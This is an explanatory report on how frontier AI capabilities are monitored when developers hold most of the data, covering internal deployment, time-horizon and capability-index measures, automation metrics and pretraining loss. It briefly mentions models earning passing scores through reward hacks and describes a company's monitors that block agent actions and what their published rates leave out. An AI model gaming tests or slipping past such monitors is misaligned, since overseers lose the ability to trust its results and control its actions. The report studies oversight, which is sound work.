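# Monitoring frontier AI capabilities when the developer supplies most of the data

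## What is monitored and who holds the data

Monitoring frontier AI means regularly assessing how capable the most advanced AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little human direction. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train these models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

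Nobody can observe general AI capability directly, so monitors track it with indicators, much as economists track the cost of living with a price index. An indicator is a number published at intervals that stands in for capability, such as a score on a set of programming problems or the share of a company's code that AI writes.

Outsiders can compute some indicators once a model is on sale. Others depend on data that only the developer has, so governments and the public rely heavily on self-reports, meaning measurements or claims that a developer publishes or files about its own models or work. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. Anthropic acknowledged this when it presented *Measurements for understanding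 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of proposed metrics from September 2026, writing, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

### From training to release

For a monitor, a model's life has three stages: training, internal use and release.

Training has two parts, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the developer tracks its progress through pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This is how the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The public sees almost nothing of either part. Labs rarely share data such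 as loss curves, Kaplan writes, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to labs developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. This stage can last for months. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Some models may never leave this stage. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in that study, half expected companies to keep models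 capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public deployment. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered one unreleased system, called "Model 2". Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two of Anthropic's other models.

Outsiders learn much more about a model once it is released. Customers find faults, researchers run their own tests, and journalists and competitors look for weaknesses. The developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports test results and safety findings. But outsiders are examining the version on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and that internal systems may be able to do things no customer's version can, such as launch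 training runs. One researcher in the interview study expected companies to hold back their strongest models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

The boundary between internal and public is therefore less clear than the three stages suggest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the work a model does, so a model anyone can buy still counts if it also helps to train its successor. The more common, narrower definition covers only models that staff use and the company has not released.

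### What only the company can see

Several kinds of data stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them:

- the internal models themselves, including which ones exist and who may use them;
- training records, such as loss curves;
- the use of computing power, for example how much of it goes to running internal models;
- staff workflows, such as how long AI agents work without steering, or what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
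- unpublished test results, often from test suites that nobody outside the company holds.

METR has seen more of this material than most outsiders. Its staff studied Anthropic's data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the material included performance results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute (computing power) and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

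An outsider without such access cannot tell from a released model how the company improved it. The improvement might come from a larger computing budget, a clever idea or AI agents doing half the experiments. These explanations imply very different futures, and only internal records can distinguish them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article, makes the same point about public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run), which measure what models can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development.

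Outsiders can see even less before a model is released. A product on the market leaves traces whether or not its developer cooperates, but Kwon and Casper argue that internal use leaves no such traces. There may also be no fixed model to measure, because a company can keep retraining an internal model, connect it to new tools or split it into variants without issuing a new version. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents has to know what to ask for and from whom.

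Some information gets out despite developers' secrecy. Researchers in the interview study mentioned insiders who disclose milestones, a culture of boasting and the commercial pressure to sell what one has built. Computing power may also be easier to check than the rest. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But scattered leaks do not provide an indicator that anyone could track from quarter to quarter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, concludes that developers are best placed to track how far AI has automated their research, and that outsiders would infer it far less reliably from indirect signals.

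Companies have some good reasons for withholding data. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power can expose research strategy, details of safeguards can help an attacker, and news that one company has shifted resources toward internal use may push its rivals to do the same. They add that a company may also have a less respectable motive, which is to avoid the scrutiny that follows from admitting how little humans supervise its models. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence.

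### The monitoring chain

Monitoring is useful only if someone measures a model's capabilities, someone reports the result, someone else checks it, the public learns of it, and a person with authority acts on it.

Developers do most of the measuring because only they can test a model before anyone else has it. Outside groups measure what they can access. METR tests public models and, among other things, estimates their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The research group Epoch AI tracks trends across companies. This work is getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR update from November.

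The developer is also responsible for reporting, through system cards, periodic risk reports and, under recent laws in California and New York, confidential quarterly summaries to state authorities.

Outside assessors, meaning people or bodies other than the developer, test models or check the developer's claims. Sarma and colleagues list METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND itself among the nongovernmental groups that do some of this work, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the government bodies. In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports. The assessors are few, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that by July they were under strain from the pace of development and the cost of computing.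 Regulators are not making up for the shortage. Kwon and Casper found that neither state law gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries they receive.

Publication is a separate step because an assessor may not be able to publish everything it learns. Anthropic had a redaction right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), meaning it could remove non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot retrace much of the reasoning behind them.

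The final step is action. A legislature, a regulator or the developer could act, but at present it is usually the developer who decides whether to delay a model, restrict it or proceed. The developer therefore takes part in all five steps: it measures, writes the report, grants the access needed for checking, may redact what the assessor publishes, and decides what to do.

### False, selective and late reports

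A developer's report can be false, selective, or late. It is false if a figure in it is wrong, whether through dishonesty or by mistake. It is selective if its figures are correct but the developer has left out others that would change a reader's conclusion. It is late if it arrives after a decision it could have informed.

The remedies are verification, revision and timeliness. Verification means an independent party compares the report with the underlying records, including those the developer did not publish. Revision means the issuer replaces a figure when better data arrive, explains the change and keeps the earlier figure visible. Timeliness means a firm limit on the reporting lag, the time between a change in capability and when the monitor learns of it.

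A hypothetical case shows how the failures combine. On March 1, a developer gives its staff a new model that is stronger than any it sells. The developer has already run five tests on the model, each scored out of 100. On July 1, it releases the model and publishes two of the results. On September 1, it corrects one of them after discovering that its grading software had rejected some valid answers. Outsiders already know how the company's previous model scored on all five tests.

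| Test | Previous model | New model | Published July 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 60 | 66, later corrected to 72 | Yes |
| Science questions | 70 | 74 | Yes |
| Reproducing published research | 30 | 55 | No |
| Long software projects | 35 | 60 | No |
| Speeding up training code | 25 | 54 | No |

Between March and the end of June, outsiders believed that the previous model was the company's best, while the company's records showed an average gain of 17.8 points. On July 1 outsiders learned of two gains, of 6 and 4 points, and concluded that the company had made a modest gain of about 5 points that summer, which was wrong about both the size and the date. On September 1 the correction raised their estimate to 8 points, but the true average across all five tests was 19.

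Suppose a regulator had decided in advance that an average gain of 10 points should trigger attention. The company's internal figures passed this early-warning threshold on March 1, but the public figures never did, even though nobody lied.

Any one remedy would have left much of the problem in place. A rule that developers must report within 30 days of first internal use would have moved disclosure up to March 31, but the company could still have picked the same two tests. An assessor who checked only the published numbers might have caught the grading error in July but would have missed the three large gains. Revision did correct one number, two months after release.

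Real cases are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely see all the data. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of July 15. METR, which had also read a private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" under way at the time.

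### Why the numbers matter now

A sixteen-week lag matters more when models improve faster. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, and Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the same lag now hides about twice as much progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

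Company leaders have begun to discuss slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in an essay of September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. This commitment would be voluntary, and a company would have to hold back its next model on the basis of its own measurements. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, along with his reservations about using loss as the basis for a limit. Governments that wanted to impose a slowdown would also need data. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing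 Window* that a state cannot slow or steer AI development unless it can monitor training within its borders.

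## Capability scores that outsiders can compute

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) dominate the public argument about how fast AI is improving. Outsiders compute both without needing developers' internal records. METR runs its own tests on models that anyone can pay to use, but it still depends on developers for access to them. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model, and some of those results come from developers.

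### Time horizon

A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than the person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, but people often misread it as how long the model can work alone.

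METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks in its suite. There are 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. A task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's value instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

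The model then tries each task six times. METR's staff check the results for reward hacks, where a model earns a passing score without doing the work, and confirm that the model was allowed enough text to finish. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's overall strength, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when P is one half, so the time horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) equals α/β.

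Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 24 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter for this reason.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

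The human times are a weak point. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors come to each task without the background an employee would have. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a critique of all the main capability measures, mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks taken from METR's codebase. There is also an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way.

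Anyone can redo the statistics, since METR publishes its data, but getting new data is harder. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, so its chart excludes companies' internal models, and it skips some releases for lack of staff. Developers also withdraw some older models, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it introduced its current suite in January.

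### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only if its suite includes enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% point at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote Cotra's colleague David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

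In May, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It could estimate only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval runs from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take well over a working week. It lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so these figures alone could not show that the newer model was stronger. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because the chart became least informative about the most capable models.

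METR responded by building a harder suite, and in November Kinniment and colleagues published results that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the new suite OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

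Extending the suite again will be expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work to produce one data point, and some attempts will fail. METR will therefore probably rely more on estimated human times as tasks get longer, which is where accurate timings matter most.

The models looked weaker on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't grade work like this, so METR has to use expert judgment, which is slower and harder for others to check.

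How much a week-long horizon means for real work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths of tasks that OpenAI and Google had reported their models completing internally. At 80% success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain some of the gap. But METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, and if that difference matters a great deal, one would expect a gap like this. Outsiders can't settle the question alone, since the companies supply the figures for their internal work.

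### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary benchmarks have the same ceiling problem and usually reach it sooner. Epoch AI's answer is to link many of them together, so that harder tests take over as models master the easier ones. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The central formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where P is the score a model should get on a test, C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the slope, meaning how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows the rest for a slope of 0.1.

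| Model's ability relative to the test | Expected score | Gain if the model improves by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below | 12% | 6 percentage points |
| Equal | 50% | 12 percentage points |
| 10 points above | 73% | 9 percentage points |
| 30 points above | 95% | 2 percentage points |

An easy test barely separates strong models. Two models that differ by five points of ability will score 12 percentage points apart on a test whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, a gap that is easy to see. If the test is far too easy for both, they will score less than two percentage points apart, and a few badly worded questions could account for that.

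Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores it has. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model's ability and every test's difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

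The same procedure works when some results are missing. Suppose model A scores 73% on test 1 and 50% on test 2, while model B has only taken test 2 and scores 73%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 10 points stronger than A, and the formula predicts that B would score 88% on test 1. Chess ratings similarly compare two players through opponents they have in common.

The index relies heavily on this. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Estimates are less precise when few results link a model to the others. In Epoch AI's data for models released up to December 2025, GPT-5.1 scores 150, with an interval of 149 to 152, while Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, scores 85, with an interval of 33 to 100. The method also assumes that missing results would have resembled the reported ones, which is doubtful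 if a developer chose which results to publish.

Epoch AI uses developers' own scores partly because some models have no others. Its list includes Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, large models that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind never released. Outsiders could not test them, so they had to use the results in the companies' papers. For newer models, the reason is more often time and money. A developer can publish dozens of results on the day of release, while an outside group needs days or weeks to run a demanding test and has to pay for the computing. If Epoch AI left out every self-reported score, it would lose some models altogether and weaken the links between others.

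Scores near the top of the index are close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The 2025 intervals for leading models were mostly between three and eight points wide, and if the newer ones are similar, a two-point lead is weak evidence of greater capability. The order also depends on the choice of tests. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

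A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI later gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee, according to an article by Hong (2026) on how Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra handle such work.

### Has progress accelerated?

A score and a release date for each model are enough to check whether scores are rising faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this question with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

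Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. The others were a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

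A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data only (up to June 2024 for the ECI) and measured its prediction error over the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test, until the data ran out. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example with only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve predicted best.

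Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Across the other three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. However, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate or whether it is still rising.

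The result is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after it knew they had done well, which a forecaster in 2023 would not have known to do. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

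### Does "twice as fast" depend on the scale?

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, but that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October 2024.

Lewis argues that neither number can be the right one, because no scale of AI capability has equal units. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has shown that each extra point of ECI is the same amount of extra ability. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed in its formula, and another curve would space the models differently. Epoch AI's researchers tried a straight line with flat ends instead, and it fitted the scores equally well.

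Measuring capability in hours of time horizon leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute of horizon represents an equal amount of ability, the step between these two versions was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem. The step becomes about 1.3 doublings, and METR's exponential trend becomes nearly a straight line. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six more percentage points of METR's tasks, so the steep chart of horizons and the gentler chart of tasks solved show much the same progress.

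Lewis has a second, more specific worry about 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and they tested what those models are good at, namely mathematics, coding and long chains of steps. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar change in content, from very short tasks to longer ones. Both measures might have accelerated partly because the tests changed, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems. WeirdML, a single test without such a change, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had not trained their models for tests of this kind. The existing data fit both explanations, and Lewis accepts that the case is far from conclusive.

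The general point is correct, but many claims do not depend on equal units. The date on which a model first completed a given task is the same on every scale. Comparisons of two companies over the same range of capability are also unaffected. If one company needs six months to get from the level of GPT-5 to that of GPT-6 Astra and another needs twelve, the first was twice as fast however the levels in between are spaced. Equal units matter when comparing progress over different ranges. The claim that "the frontier is moving faster than last year" always involves such a comparison, because the frontier crosses each range only once.

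For that claim, the time horizon has an advantage over the ECI because its unit means something outside the test. Cotra describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If they now double every 3.6 months, the length of software task that models can handle is growing much faster than it was, whatever one thinks about "ability". The doubling time is also fairly robust. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a lot. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could bias the doubling time.

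Nguyen and Fithian checked whether equal steps on METR's logarithmic scale are equally hard for AI. They mostly are, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for models than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was in that range, and today's frontier models are far beyond it. Correcting for this would make progress in the GPT-4 period look smaller and, if anything, make the later acceleration look larger.

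So a claim of "twice as fast" can be meaningful only if it names the scale, and this includes METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic.

### Government tests of particular abilities

Lewis advises asking narrower questions. For instance, one can investigate whether AI has become a serious cybersecurity risk by looking at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking skill, without deciding how capable AI is in general.

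Government testers mostly work this way. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, and acting without human oversight. It has published results for individual models and now issues a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute, describes the tests behind such publications. Some are sets of questions that software can grade. In others, a model has to break into a computer and find hidden text, or experts try to get dangerous help from it. The most expensive are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

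Uplift studies measure what a person can do with the model's help, which is closest to what a government wants to know. They are slow, so the institute planned to work in tiers. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, and a worrying result would lead to closer study lasting up to several weeks. The institute did not think its tests could certify a model as safe. It said it was still far from being able to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model.

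The institute periodically runs its automated tests on public models, which gives it a baseline without special help from developers. Testing a model before release, however, which the institute described as work it did with companies, depends on a company handing over the model early enough for the tests to finish.

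## Measures that only the developer can take

Public tests can't show how much of a company's research its models carry out, how well staff supervise them, or how the next model is doing in training. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence about automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Companies disclosed more in autumn 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how far AI had taken over their research, and then OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses.

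### How much of the research AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic began with the data that was easiest to collect. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also had Claude judge records of coding sessions. By that measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

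In September Anthropic added an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude evaluator gave each task an automation level.

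The levels come from a scale that Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through stages where AI assists, collaborates and leads, up to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously on any task that Anthropic measured.

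The 26% is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because the tasks Claude leads still take time. The calculation also assumes that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, which may not be true of an index built from task categories.

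The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is also hard to interpret, because a task counts as AI-led only once it passes a threshold. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them past it at once.

A bigger weakness is that one Claude rates the work of another. The two may share blind spots, and a second opinion would then add little. The rater could also give AI too much credit because it works from documents. Agents leave a complete log of what they do, while a researcher who settles a project's direction over lunch may leave no record. One remedy would be for Anthropic to have the researchers who did the tasks rate a random sample themselves, and to publish how often they agree with Claude. Anthropic also plans to have embedded assessors from several organizations monitor the figures.

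OpenAI measured how much its researchers use AI agents. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. 龙 summarized the data behind the post in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. According to that summary, by mid-August agents in the research division were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

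These figures measure activity. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse, so 3.1 agent days are not equivalent to 3.1 days of human output. OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but it noted that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. The breakdown by task is more informative. Most of the growth was in writing code, technical help and review, and running and debugging experiments. Decisions about what to work on, or whether to stop, made up only a small part of what the agents produced.

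Google DeepMind looked at the results of research instead. In October it reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code (software in actual use). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

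In principle this is the better test, because faster research matters to outsiders mainly if it produces better models sooner. But research that AI speeds up today may not show up in a model for months. Outsiders also can't recompute an internal index or check whether a different choice of tests would have produced a bend. The company's own view may also have changed. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

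### Oversight of agents and use of computing power

Anthropic's second September metric concerns how well the company can watch its AI agents and step in. One monitoring system checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block or change them. IT之家 reports that in August it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to more than 20,000 blocked actions. Another system reads the records afterward. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and roughly the 50 most serious go to a human.

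A low block rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the actions it should block. A monitor that missed nine out of ten dangerous actions would have a lower block rate than one that missed none. The published figures leave out the miss rate, which a company can estimate by having agents deliberately attempt forbidden actions and counting how many get through. Humans also review only 50 of 100,000 transcripts, or one in 2,000, so the figures mostly describe AI systems checking other AI systems.

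The remaining metric is how Anthropic divides its computing power between AI development and safety research. Anthropic measured it over one week, July 13 to 20. It cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing understates the effort spent on safety. A single week can also mislead, because a large training run temporarily takes up a lot of capacity. A quarterly average would be harder to distort, whether by accident or by choosing a favorable week. Still, an outsider could check this metric against computing records more easily than they could check a rating by Claude.

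Anthropic publishes these numbers partly because it expects all of them to change if companies coordinate to slow down. A fall in the share of a company's computing that goes to AI development would be some evidence that the company was keeping to such an agreement.

### Pretraining loss

The figures on automation describe how a company works. Pretraining loss describes the model itself, at a point when no outsider can test it.

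A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the loss, the developer takes a held-out text, meaning one the model did not train on, and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually followed. The loss is the average of −log p over all N tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

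If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is the average, 1.07. Most of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

Anyone can take this measurement on an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. With a closed model, customers normally get the finished assistant, after reinforcement learning. The base model, which comes out of pretraining, stays inside the company.

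Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss should become a shared measure for all developers. He starts from the result in information theory that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. He thinks most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. If so, tracking progress in compression would get closer to the source of new abilities than any test of particular skills.

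Loss also needs no human graders or estimates of how long tasks take people, and it keeps falling long after models have reached full marks on a benchmark. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Speaking personally, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus considered it a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes this and many other reactions.

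### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models have losses below 0.8, and OpenAI said one at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

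METR fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI had also plotted an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of the fit.

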